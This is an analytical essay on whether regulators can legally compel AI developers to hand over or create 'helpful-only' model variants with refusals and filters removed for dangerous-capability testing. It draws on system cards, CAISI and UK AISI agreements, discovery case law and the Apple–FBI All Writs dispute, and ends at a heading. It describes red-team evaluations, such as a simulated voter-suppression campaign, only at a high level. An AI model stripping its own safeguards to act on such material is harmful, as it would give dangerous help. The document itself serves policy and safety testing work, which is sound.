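# Whether regulators can compel AI developers to build safeguard-free model variants for testing

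## Models without safeguards and why testers want them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Government bodies that test these models for dangerous capabilities often want a version that does not refuse. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers have so far supplied such versions by agreement. It is much less clear what a government could do if a developer declined or would first have to make such a version, because most of the relevant law developed around other industries.

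### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program has the model predict text or attempt a task, measures how far the result is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to bring the next result a little closer. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, so developers guard them closely.

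A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. Training itself comes in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the model its general knowledge, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, and which normally takes far less computing power than pretraining did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes this sequence and mentions the "snapshots", or checkpoints, that the company takes along the way. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model.)

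Most of the knowledge a model would need to help with something dangerous comes from pretraining, while its tendency to refuse comes from later training. Both are stored in the same weights, with no separate component for refusals. A developer can therefore hand over a model that does not refuse only if it already has a version of the weights that behaves that way, or makes one.

### Three layers of safeguards

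Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and they come in three layers. The innermost is the model's training to refuse such requests, which works most of the time. In one test of Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent (a system that writes and runs software with little supervision), Anthropic tried 61 requests that broke its rules, ten times each, without the extra protections the released product may have. The model refused in 89% of cases.

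External filters are separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block what they classify as dangerous. Anthropic runs such filters in real time against chemical and biological misuse, and its access controls let it exempt particular customers from them. It has also sold one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to their joint system card, Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a restricted group. A less guarded version therefore doesn't have to be a separately trained model, at least when the safeguard is outside the model's weights.

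The outermost layer is the developer's terms of use (Anthropic's are called the Usage Policy), a contract that forbids customers from seeking certain kinds of help, whether or not the model would give it. These terms can also hinder testers. The 61 requests in the coding test violated the Usage Policy by design, so an outside researcher who sent them from an ordinary account would breach the contract.

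Developers remove each layer of safeguards differently. A developer can waive its terms of use in a letter, and it can switch off a filter on its own servers for a single account without changing the model. Learned refusals are harder to remove because they are in the weights. A tester who wants a model without them needs different weights, which the developer either has in storage or would have to produce by more training.

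### Helpful-only models

Many developers' tests rely on a "helpful-only" model, a variant trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card describes one in several places, but not quite consistently. The introduction refers to a version that "does not include any safeguards", the chapter on biological weapons to one with harmlessness safeguards removed, and a later chapter on influence campaigns to one with "reduced harmlessness training". A model with reduced harmlessness training may still refuse some requests. The difference matters little inside a company, where the staff know what they made, but a regulator who ordered "the helpful-only model" would need to specify which version it meant.

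Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Opus 5 and on the helpful-only version. For each test, it reported the highest score any of them reached as an estimate of the most the model could do. It did not run tests with human participants this time, because it judged Opus 5 no more capable in this field than Mythos 5.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, recorded an "uplift trial" that Anthropic ran on an earlier model. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute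 listed no such trial for the other six developers it looked at (DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI). Those six may still have had helpful-only models in July 2025, since a developer can use one in automated tests without running a trial on people, but a regulator cannot assume that every developer has a suitable variant ready.

### What a refusal hides

A capability test measures whether a model can do something. If the model refuses, the tester has no work to grade and cannot tell whether it could have done the task. That distinction matters for a risk assessment, though perhaps not much for everyday use, because refusals sometimes fail and anyone who stole the weights could modify the model.

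The influence-campaign test in the Opus 5 system card shows how much of a model's capability refusals can hide. Anthropic built simulated social media platforms and gave the model tools to create accounts, publish posts and track the response. It told the model to run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to depress turnout for a political candidate or to inflame divisions between demographic groups. The simulated platforms banned accounts and limited activity, as real ones do. Anthropic ran each of the two scenarios eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

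| Helpful-only variant of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions of all four models refused the tasks, so a tester with access only to those versions could not have ranked the models. When the refusals were removed, one model scored five points higher than another on the voter-suppression task. The helpful-only results also provided some reassurance that refusals could not have, because Anthropic concluded from them that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction to run a real campaign.

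The evidence is limited because Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own model in a simulated environment. It also published no score for the fully trained versions, reporting only that they refused. A helpful-only score indicates what a model's safeguards prevent, so it does not measure the risk from the product on sale, which has those safeguards in place.

Testers also use such variants to test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers a range of models, from completely unprotected ones to ones with every safeguard in place. The unprotected models give testers a baseline for seeing what each added layer contributes. According to the post, helpful-only variants also let testers score harmful outputs more precisely and benchmark what the models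 could do.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The American body in that post is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The fullest official account of its practice is NIST's short statement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing models before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST wrote that developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards" so that it can test thoroughly for national security risks. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says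 the purpose is to understand the models' "unmitigated capabilities".

No available account of how common the practice is goes further than "frequently." NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations used such models or which developers supplied them. The most important gap for the legal question is that NIST also did not say whether any developer had trained a variant specially for CAISI or had only passed on one that it already kept for its own tests.

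The new agreements brought the number of developers to five, including the earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). Some press coverage took this to mean every major American developer, overlooking Meta. Seven weeks later, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to join.

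This testing depends on developers' consent. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, and the only one concerning access to companies' models is to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers. The list includes no regulatory mandate for CAISI, which is a testing body. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI also lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, because lawmakers had introduced draft bills to write it into statute but had passed none. The broader testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

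The centre, which signed the May 2026 agreements as CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders now have little way of learning what developers give it.

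That British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has had similar access. It credited Anthropic and OpenAI with "in-depth model access" that included non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic gave both the institute and CAISI the range of unprotected and protected models it described in 2025. Microsoft announced agreements with the institute and CAISI on the same day in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A month earlier, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

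Such access can stop at any time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had declined to give the institute the model for testing before the release, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published the article. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government responded publicly by stressing its continuing collaboration with both companies, and ITPro mentions no legal power that the government might have used instead.

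### When a developer declines

Voluntary testing can fail in two ways. The developer may have a helpful-only checkpoint and decline to share it. Demanding that checkpoint would be compelled production, a legal duty to hand over, or give access to, something that already exists. Or the developer may have no suitable variant, perhaps because it never trained one or because the regulator wants something different from what it has. Ordering the developer to make one would be compelled creation, a legal duty to make something that does not yet exist. The developer could then also object to the cost and danger of building it.

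A government that wants to compel a developer to provide a model without safeguards has a few legal instruments. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can place a duty on developers directly or authorize an agency to do so. A subpoena is a formal demand, enforceable in court, for testimony or for documents and other things in the recipient's possession. A court writ is a written order to do something or to stop doing it. In the United States, the All Writs Act, first enacted in 1789, lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out the jurisdiction they already have. A test order is a regulator's order, made under a statute, that requires a company to run tests and report the results, which may be information that did not exist before.

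In the United States, all four are subject to the Constitution. Developers are most likely to invoke the First Amendment, which restricts compelled speech, meaning expression that the government forces someone to make. That objection depends on whether writing code or training a model counts as expression.

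## Handing over a model compared with making a new one

In American law, a demand for evidence normally covers only what the recipient already has. This limit comes mainly from Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34, which governs discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must show the other its relevant evidence. The rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, lets one party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, electronic data and physical objects in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Rule 45 lets a party use a subpoena to make similar demands of people and companies outside the lawsuit.

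Neither rule expressly bars courts from ordering someone to create something. Judges infer that limit from the words "possession, custody, or control". In *Musket Corporation v. Star Fuel of Oklahoma LLC* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma quoted a leading treatise's reasoning that a party cannot possess or control a thing that does not exist, so a court cannot require it to produce a document "yet to be prepared". In *Alexander v. FBI* (2000), the plaintiffs wanted a list of the people whose FBI reports the White House had requested. No such list existed, and the court declined to make the defendants write one, as National Law Review recounts.

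Federal courts disagree about what "control" means. The Sedona Conference's *Possession Custody Control* (2024) reports that some circuits ask whether a party has a legal right to obtain the thing, while others ask whether the party could get it in practice. A developer that stores its checkpoints on rented cloud servers would probably have control under either test. The disagreement would matter more if the only helpful-only variant belonged to a business partner or a foreign affiliate.

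### Queries, conversions and unused settings

A company often has to do some work to comply with a request, and courts don't treat all such work as making something new. Rule 34, as given in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, covers stored data even if the company must first translate it into a "reasonably usable form". This can take a lot of work. In a copyright suit by artists and writers, Google told the court that finding its training datasets, converting them and giving the plaintiffs access had taken "many hundreds of engineering hours", according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*.

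Databases are harder to deal with because the data may exist even when the requested document does not. K&L Gates' *Watson Carpet & Floor Covering, Inc. v. Mohawk Ind., Inc* (2013) summarises a case in which the plaintiff asked for sales reports comparing several districts. Mohawk could have built them from archives and backups, but the court refused to order it to. In a more recent case described by LexBlog, a plaintiff withheld a database, arguing that it contained "raw data" and that it had no duty to create a document. Magistrate Judge Parker rejected that argument. The outcomes may differ because Watson Carpet wanted finished reports, while the party requesting the database wanted the information itself. If so, a regulator would do better to ask for weights, training data and training code than for a new model made from them.

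Courts draw a similar line under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not require agencies to create or retain documents. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2021), a federal appeals court held that running a query to extract data from an existing database does not create a new record.

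Two decisions by Florence-Marie Cooper, a federal judge in Los Angeles, are closer to the problem of altering a model. In 2002, film and television companies were suing Sonicblue, which made a digital video recorder called ReplayTV. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, had ordered Sonicblue to write software that would record what its customers watched, which advertisements they skipped and what they sent to other people. Cooper reversed the order. According to the Associated Press's *Judge Reverses Order for Sonicblue to Track, Share Viewer Data*, she found that complying would take about four months and "a major software development effort", and wrote that a party need not create new documents "solely for their production".

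Five years later Cooper upheld an order requiring TorrentSpy, a search engine for files that people used to download films, to start logging users' requests. Its server software could do this, but the company had never used the feature. As Proskauer's *Discovery Ruling Raises Significant Privacy and eDiscovery Concerns* (2007) explains, the magistrate judge who issued the order held that logging would not mean creating new data, because the data already passed through the servers' short-term memory. In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (2007), Cooper agreed that such data are "stored", even if they last only a few hours. About a month before the magistrate judge's hearing, TorrentSpy had begun sending its traffic through an outside company. Cooper found that TorrentSpy still controlled the data, because it could route them back to its own servers.

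TorrentSpy's logs were technically new files too, but TorrentSpy already received the information and had software that could save it. Sonicblue had neither the information nor a program to collect it.

### What regulators can demand

Rules 34 and 45 apply to lawsuits. A regulator that is still investigating relies on its own statute, which may let it issue administrative subpoenas, which are demands sent without first asking a judge. If the company refuses, the agency goes to court, and the judge applies a test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Judges can also refuse to enforce an unreasonably burdensome subpoena.

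The *Morton Salt* test does not depend on whether the information already exists. In that case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had told salt producers to file detailed reports on whether they were obeying an earlier order about their pricing. The Supreme Court held that the companies had to prepare these reports, which did not yet exist.

The FTC's authority came from section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the clearest exception to the ordinary rule. It lets the FTC require a company to file special reports or written answers to specific questions, in whatever form the FTC prescribes, even if the FTC does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used it to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI investments and partnerships.

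Section 6(b), however, covers reports and answers, and a model is neither. The FTC could ask a developer how its model scores on a weapons test with the refusals removed. A developer that had run such a test would have to answer, but one that had not could reply that it did not know. Section 6(b) does not mention experiments, so the FTC would have to argue that its power to demand a report includes the power to order the work needed to write it. That argument is easier to make for adding up sales figures than for training a model.

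The executive branch has used a similar power on AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, rested mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey particular industries. The order required developers to report on their training, their security and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it did not ask for copies of the models.

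### Discovery in lawsuits against AI developers

Copyright plaintiffs have already obtained a good deal of internal material from AI developers. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to give a group of authors a complete training dataset, under a security protocol that the two sides had to file under seal. In *The New York Times*' suit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code, but only under secure conditions. Authors suing Meta won part of their request for the datasets Meta used for fine-tuning. Judge Hixson reasoned that they did not first have to prove that the datasets contained their books, according to eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025).

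In the largest dispute, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million of its users' ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Wang rejected the offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three reasons why she thought the privacy risk acceptable: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the material. OpenAI had to do some work to prepare the logs, but the reported arguments were about privacy, relevance and burden, not about whether it could be made to create something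 new.

In a suit over song lyrics, a court ordered the publishers suing Anthropic, not Anthropic itself, to work out new information. The publishers argued that Claude's guardrails had failed to stop it from reproducing lyrics, and Anthropic wanted to know how often the publishers' own investigators had tried and failed to get them. Anthropic had produced a random sample of five million prompts and outputs. The court told the publishers to count how many of these were theirs, how many of those had yielded lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) records another dispute over whether the publishers owed the same counts for about 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by keyword search. The demand for counts came through an interrogatory,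 a written question that the other side must answer. Like a section 6(b) report, it could require information that nobody had yet written down.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen declined to impose a comparable task on Google when she denied the plaintiffs' motion to make it identify every work of theirs in its training data. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen denies Plaintiffs' motion* (2025), the only way to identify the works was to examine datasets that Google had already turned over. The denial fits the rule against making a party create new material, but a judge could have reached the same result on burden alone, since the plaintiffs could search the data themselves.

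Developers have also disputed which models a request covers. In December 2024, OpenAI called a request for all the models behind ChatGPT unduly burdensome, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Limit 'Models' It Must Produce in Copyright Case* (2024). Saveri and Wakefield's *Discovery Statement re DBRX in In re Mosaic* (2025), a joint letter by opposing lawyers, concerns DBRX, a newer model that the authors suing Databricks had not mentioned in their complaint. Databricks replied that DBRX was a separate model and that it had already produced more than 40 terabytes of data about the older ones. Each side could cite a favourable earlier ruling on OpenAI's models. A regulator would face the same objection if it asked for "the model" expecting an internal variant.

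In all of these disputes, the data, code or model already existed, and no judge had to decide whether to make a developer train a new model.

### Six demands on one developer

Suppose a fictional developer, Oakmere, sells access to a model that runs on its own servers. It has kept a helpful-only checkpoint of last year's model but has never made one of the current model. Filters scan all requests and answers except those of a few vetted biology laboratories. Oakmere waives its terms of use for testers it hires, but it has never given outsiders its weights or let them fine-tune its models. A regulator can demand only things in Oakmere's possession, custody or control.

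The ordinary rule depends mainly on whether the thing already exists. Two other useful questions are who would do the work and whether the weights would change. Sonicblue's months of programming counted heavily in its favour, and new weights are the clearest sign of a new model. Oakmere will find it harder to argue that the regulator wants something new or costly if it already offers the same thing to someone else.

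| Demand | Does the thing exist? | Who does the work? | Do the weights change? | Does Oakmere offer it to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand over the helpful-only checkpoint | Yes | Oakmere copies a file | No | No |
| 2. Drop the terms of use | The model does | Oakmere writes a letter | No | Yes, to hired testers |
| 3. Switch off external filters | The model does | Oakmere changes a setting | No | Yes, to some laboratories |
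| 4. Let the regulator modify a copy | The original does, the variant does not | The regulator | Yes, in the copy | No |
| 5. Make a helpful-only variant of the current model | No | Oakmere | Yes | No |
| 6. Fine-tune a variant to the regulator's specification | No | Oakmere, to the regulator's design | Yes | No |

The existing checkpoint is the easiest case. Oakmere could still object that it is a trade secret or that someone might steal it from the regulator, but courts usually handle such objections with protective orders and secure rooms. The regulator's main problem would be that the checkpoint is a year old and may be less capable than the model on sale.

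Oakmere could drop its terms of use without making anything new, because it would only be giving up a contractual right. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was partly about contractual limits of this kind. A valid order for access would probably be enough to permit testing despite the terms, since Oakmere could hardly sue the regulator for tests that a court had told it to allow.

The ordinary rule does not cover making a helpful-only variant of the current model. Converting an old database into a usable form leaves its content unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights and may change what it can do. This difference answers the regulator's possible argument that the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights and that removing the refusals only makes it usable. Rule 34 also lets a party produce data in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them, according to Crushendo's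 *FRCP 34*, and the party need not produce the same data in a second form. Oakmere could therefore hand over only the ordinary model.

Fine-tuning to the regulator's specification is further outside the rule, because Oakmere's engineers would also have to carry out someone else's design. It is the demand most like the FBI's in 2016, when Apple refused to write new software for a locked iPhone.

### Switching off a filter and modifying a copy

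The TorrentSpy decision gives the regulator a good argument for making Oakmere save the answers that an output filter blocks. An output filter acts after the model has written its answer, so the unfiltered text is briefly in the memory of Oakmere's servers, much as users' requests were in TorrentSpy's. An input filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, so there is no answer to save. To get one, the regulator would need Oakmere to run the model on requests that the filter normally blocks.

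The regulator could avoid this difficulty by asking for access to the model rather than for its answers. Rule 34 lets a party test an existing thing, even though every test produces new results. Removing the filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the tester has the same model. Oakmere's exemption for laboratories shows that it can provide unfiltered access with little work. If Oakmere had no setting for unfiltered access and its engineers needed months to rebuild the service, its position would be closer to Sonicblue's.

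This argument is plausible but has little legal support. *Bunnell* is one trial court's decision in a private lawsuit, and Cooper stressed that it placed no burden on anyone outside the case. The judges also considered the burden on TorrentSpy and found no reasonable alternative source for the data. If an older helpful-only checkpoint would be adequate for testing, a developer could argue that the regulator has an alternative.

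It is unclear whether Rule 34's permission to "copy" and "test" allows the regulator to modify a copy of Oakmere's model. Oakmere would hand over only what it already has, and the regulator's staff would do the fine-tuning, so on a narrow reading this is compelled production. But the purpose of the handover is to make a model that Oakmere has chosen not to make.

Product-liability law offers a partial comparison, because litigants sometimes want to test an object in a way that will damage it, such as by cutting open a broken part. In *Mirchandani v. Home Depot* (2006), a federal court in Maryland asked whether such a test was reasonable and necessary, whether it would harm the other side's ability to present its case, whether a less damaging method was available and whether there were adequate safeguards. Fine-tuning a copy does not damage the original, which favours the regulator. But removing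 a model's refusals might make it more dangerous, which is not a risk when testing a broken part. Anyone who stole the regulator's copy could use it for the purposes that Oakmere's safeguards are meant to prevent.

The regulator could reduce that risk by working on Oakmere's premises, as lawyers have done when inspecting source code. Oakmere would then have to supply the computers and probably some engineers' time, so it would be doing part of the work. The answer would also change if Oakmere sold fine-tuning to customers, as some developers do. The regulator would then be asking for an existing service without the restrictions on what a customer may train the model to do.

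### The incentive not to keep a helpful-only model

The ordinary rule gives developers a reason not to make or keep helpful-only models. Oakmere must surrender its helpful-only checkpoint only because it made one and kept it. If it had deleted the file last year, or had never trained such a model, the regulator would have to ask for a new one, and Oakmere could refuse. The developers that test their own models most thoroughly are therefore the most exposed to compelled production, because a developer that never tests what its models can do without refusals has no such model to hand over.

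Courts can limit deletion, but usually only once a dispute is expected. Cooper noted in *Bunnell* that parties must not intentionally dispose of evidence they know to be relevant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that in May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, over OpenAI's objection that this conflicted with its retention policies. A developer that routinely deletes old checkpoints before any investigation begins would normally not breach this duty. Legislatures can require developers to preserve checkpoints before any dispute arises, but a preservation requirement does not cover a checkpoint that the developer never made.

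Developers probably have little incentive to avoid making helpful-only models while they need them for their own safety tests. That incentive would grow if handing one over hurt them, for instance because a regulator leaked the model or used the test results to block a release. A developer could then mix refusal training into earlier training stages, so that no convenient checkpoint lacked it, or rely on tests that don't need a helpful-only model.

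A developer has to keep the weights of the model it sells. A regulator with the legal power to modify a copy of those weights could make its own safeguard-free variant, even if the developer had not kept one, if it had the necessary staff, computing power and security. For a body as small as CAISI, those resources may be harder to obtain than the legal power.

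## The All Writs Act and the Apple–FBI dispute

A regulator without the staff or computing power to modify a model would need an order telling the developer to do it, and discovery rules and subpoenas can seldom be used to compel that work. In 2015 and 2016, the Justice Department instead relied on the All Writs Act when it asked courts in Brooklyn and California to make Apple help unlock two iPhones. Apple could open one of them only by writing new software.

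### The text of the Act

The Act's main provision is a single sentence, reproduced in the Lowell Milken Institute's *All Writs Act Handout* (2016), that lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" if they are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In the Brooklyn decision, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016), Magistrate Judge James Orenstein divided this sentence into three requirements.

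An order under the All Writs Act must help the court exercise jurisdiction it already has. A search warrant satisfies this requirement, because carrying out the warrant is part of the court's business. The order must also be necessary or appropriate for that purpose, which courts read generously. Finally, it must be consistent with the usages and principles of law, the requirement on which the two sides in the Apple cases disagreed most. A judge may still refuse an order that meets all three requirements, because the Act permits courts to issue orders but does not require them to.

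Courts use the Act to fill gaps in other laws. In a brief in the California case, Apple (2016) gave the example of a prisoner whose testimony takes two days. A statute lets the court order the jailer to bring the prisoner to testify but does not cover where the prisoner sleeps, so the Act lets the judge decide. A judge cannot use the Act to bypass a statute that already covers the matter just because the statute's procedure is inconvenient.

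### The telephone company and the pen registers

The leading decision on compelling third parties to help investigators is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI suspected that an illegal gambling business was using two telephones at a New York address. A judge authorised it to attach pen registers, which record the numbers dialled but not the conversation. He also ordered the telephone company to provide "all information, facilities and technical assistance" the FBI needed to use them unobtrusively, with the FBI paying the company's usual rates. The company was willing to explain how to install the devices, but the FBI could not find its own location for them that the suspects would not notice. An appeals court held that judges should not order such help without specific authorisation from Congress, but the Supreme Court reversed.

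Justice White, writing for the majority, held that the Act can apply to people who have done nothing wrong if they are in a position to frustrate a court's order. He considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether its help was necessary. Judges now treat these as the three New York Telephone factors.

The company was close to the matter because the suspects were using its lines for a continuing crime, and because it was a "highly regulated public utility with a duty to serve the public". The burden was light because the work took little effort and was fully paid for, and the company could hardly find pen registers offensive when it already used them to check bills and detect fraud. Its help was necessary because the FBI could not practically carry out the surveillance without it. White also pointed to signs that Congress approved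 of pen registers. Four of the nine justices dissented at least in part.

Orenstein treated the three factors as a further test that applies only after a request has met the three requirements in the text. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, in its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), argued that the factors had replaced any separate test based on the text. On that view, a judge who found Apple closely enough connected to the case, the burden reasonable and the help necessary would not need to consider the principles of law separately.

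### Two locked iPhones

| | Brooklyn | San Bernardino, California |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | A methamphetamine conspiracy | An attack that killed 14 people |
| Owner of the phone | The suspect, Jun Feng | San Bernardino County, the attacker's employer |
| Operating system | iOS 7 | iOS 9 |
| What the government wanted from Apple | To bypass the passcode | To write and sign software that would let the FBI guess the passcode |
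| Could Apple already do it? | Yes, as it had at least 70 times | No |
| The court's first step | Orenstein invited Apple to respond | Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym issued the order before hearing from Apple |

Drug enforcement agents seized Feng's phone in June 2014 but did not seek a warrant to search it until July 2015. When they could not get past the passcode, Apple told them that it could and would unlock the phone if a court ordered it to, and supplied technical wording for the order. Instead of signing, Orenstein asked whether the Act allowed such an order. Apple's first answer dealt only with feasibility and burden. When he asked for its view on the law, the company objected to the order. Feng pleaded guilty on 29 October 2015, but the government still wanted the phone's contents to investigate other people. By February 2016, Apple and the government were disputing about a dozen such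 demands.

The county owned the San Bernardino phone and consented to the search, but the phone's user, Syed Rizwan Farook, was dead. An iPhone runs only software electronically signed by Apple, and it can permanently erase its data after too many wrong passcode guesses. On 16 February 2016, Pym ordered Apple to create software that would get around these protections, sign it and load it onto the phone. Apple could do the work at its headquarters and keep the code there. The company called the proposed software "GovtOS".

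Orenstein ruled against the government on 29 February, and in footnote 14 he compared his case with the San Bernardino case in California. Prosecutors had assured him that they were not asking Apple to develop a new capability. He replied that such "more intrusive relief" was "precisely what the government seeks" in California. The government had therefore been the first to distinguish between using an existing capability and creating one, to make its Brooklyn request look modest. The footnote did not decide the San Bernardino case, but if Orenstein was right to refuse to order help that Apple already knew how to give, an order to write new software would have been even harder to justify.

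### Powers that Congress has declined to grant

Orenstein found that the Brooklyn request easily met the Act's first two requirements. On the third, the government argued that an order is "agreeable" to the law unless a statute prohibits it, expressly or by implication. Orenstein objected that this reading made the words "usages" and "principles" redundant, since Congress could have written "agreeable to the law". He concluded that the Act's actual wording also excludes powers that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant.

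Orenstein tested the government's reading by imagining that the President asked Congress to authorise orders like this one and every member voted against the bill out of concern for privacy and data security. Under the government's reading, a court could still issue the order, because defeating a bill does not prohibit what it proposed. Congress could respond by passing a ban, but a President with the support of just over a third of either chamber could veto it and keep the power. Orenstein thought the Congress of 1789, many of whose members had helped write or ratify the Constitution, could not have meant to give away its authority in this way.

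The actual history was less clear-cut than his example. Joe Biden, then a senator, introduced a bill in 1991 to make companies ensure that investigators with legal authority could read the contents of communications. In 2009 the FBI briefed Congress on its difficulties with new technology and drafted legislation that would have covered companies such as Apple. On 8 October 2015, the day prosecutors filed the Brooklyn application, FBI Director James Comey told a Senate committee that the administration was not then seeking legislation. Orenstein inferred that the government preferred to get the power from judges, in proceedings then closed to the public, rather than risk an open debate in Congress.

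He also cited three bills from 2015 that would have barred the government from compelling this kind of help. These support his argument less well, because Congress did not pass them either, and a legislator who proposes to ban an order may believe that courts can otherwise issue it.

The California prosecutors emphasized that ambiguity, citing *United States v. Craft* (2002), in which the Supreme Court warned that failed bills are a dangerous guide to the meaning of an earlier law. Congress may reject a proposal because it dislikes the power or because it thinks the power already exists. Apple itself had acknowledged that, before Orenstein's ruling, judges seemed fairly settled in thinking that the Act allowed orders to unlock phones.

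The prosecutors' best precedent was *FTC v. Dean Foods Co.* (1966). The Federal Trade Commission had asked Congress for the authority it was trying to exercise in that case, and Congress had not acted. The Supreme Court held that this did not narrow courts' power under the All Writs Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office pointed out that Orenstein had not discussed the case. Apple replied that it concerned the Commission's powers, not the courts', but that is hard to reconcile with the passage prosecutors quoted, which names the All Writs Act. A better distinction is that the passage concerns "traditional judicial remedies", which do not include an order to write an operating system.

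Apple also had precedent for treating congressional inaction as meaningful. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court gave weight to Congress's failure to act on an issue it had long been acutely aware of. Apple argued that Congress was similarly aware of encryption after years of FBI lobbying. The weight of inaction therefore depends on how closely Congress considered the specific power, which leaves judges considerable discretion.

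In California, Apple read the Act more narrowly than Orenstein had. It argued that the Act covers only writs with roots in the common law, the judge-made law that American courts inherited from England, and that no such writ had ever made an outsider build something for investigators. The closest comparison it found was an order to perform a personal-services contract, which common-law courts refused to issue. Prosecutors answered with *Price v. Johnston* (1948), in which the Supreme Court refused to limit the Act to the forms of writ known in 1789. Apple replied that *Price* had only adapted an old writ, habeas corpus, to a new use. Apple's argument has some force, but the Supreme Court had already allowed an order compelling help with a pen register, which had no obvious common-law precedent either.

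### CALEA's limits on design and decryption

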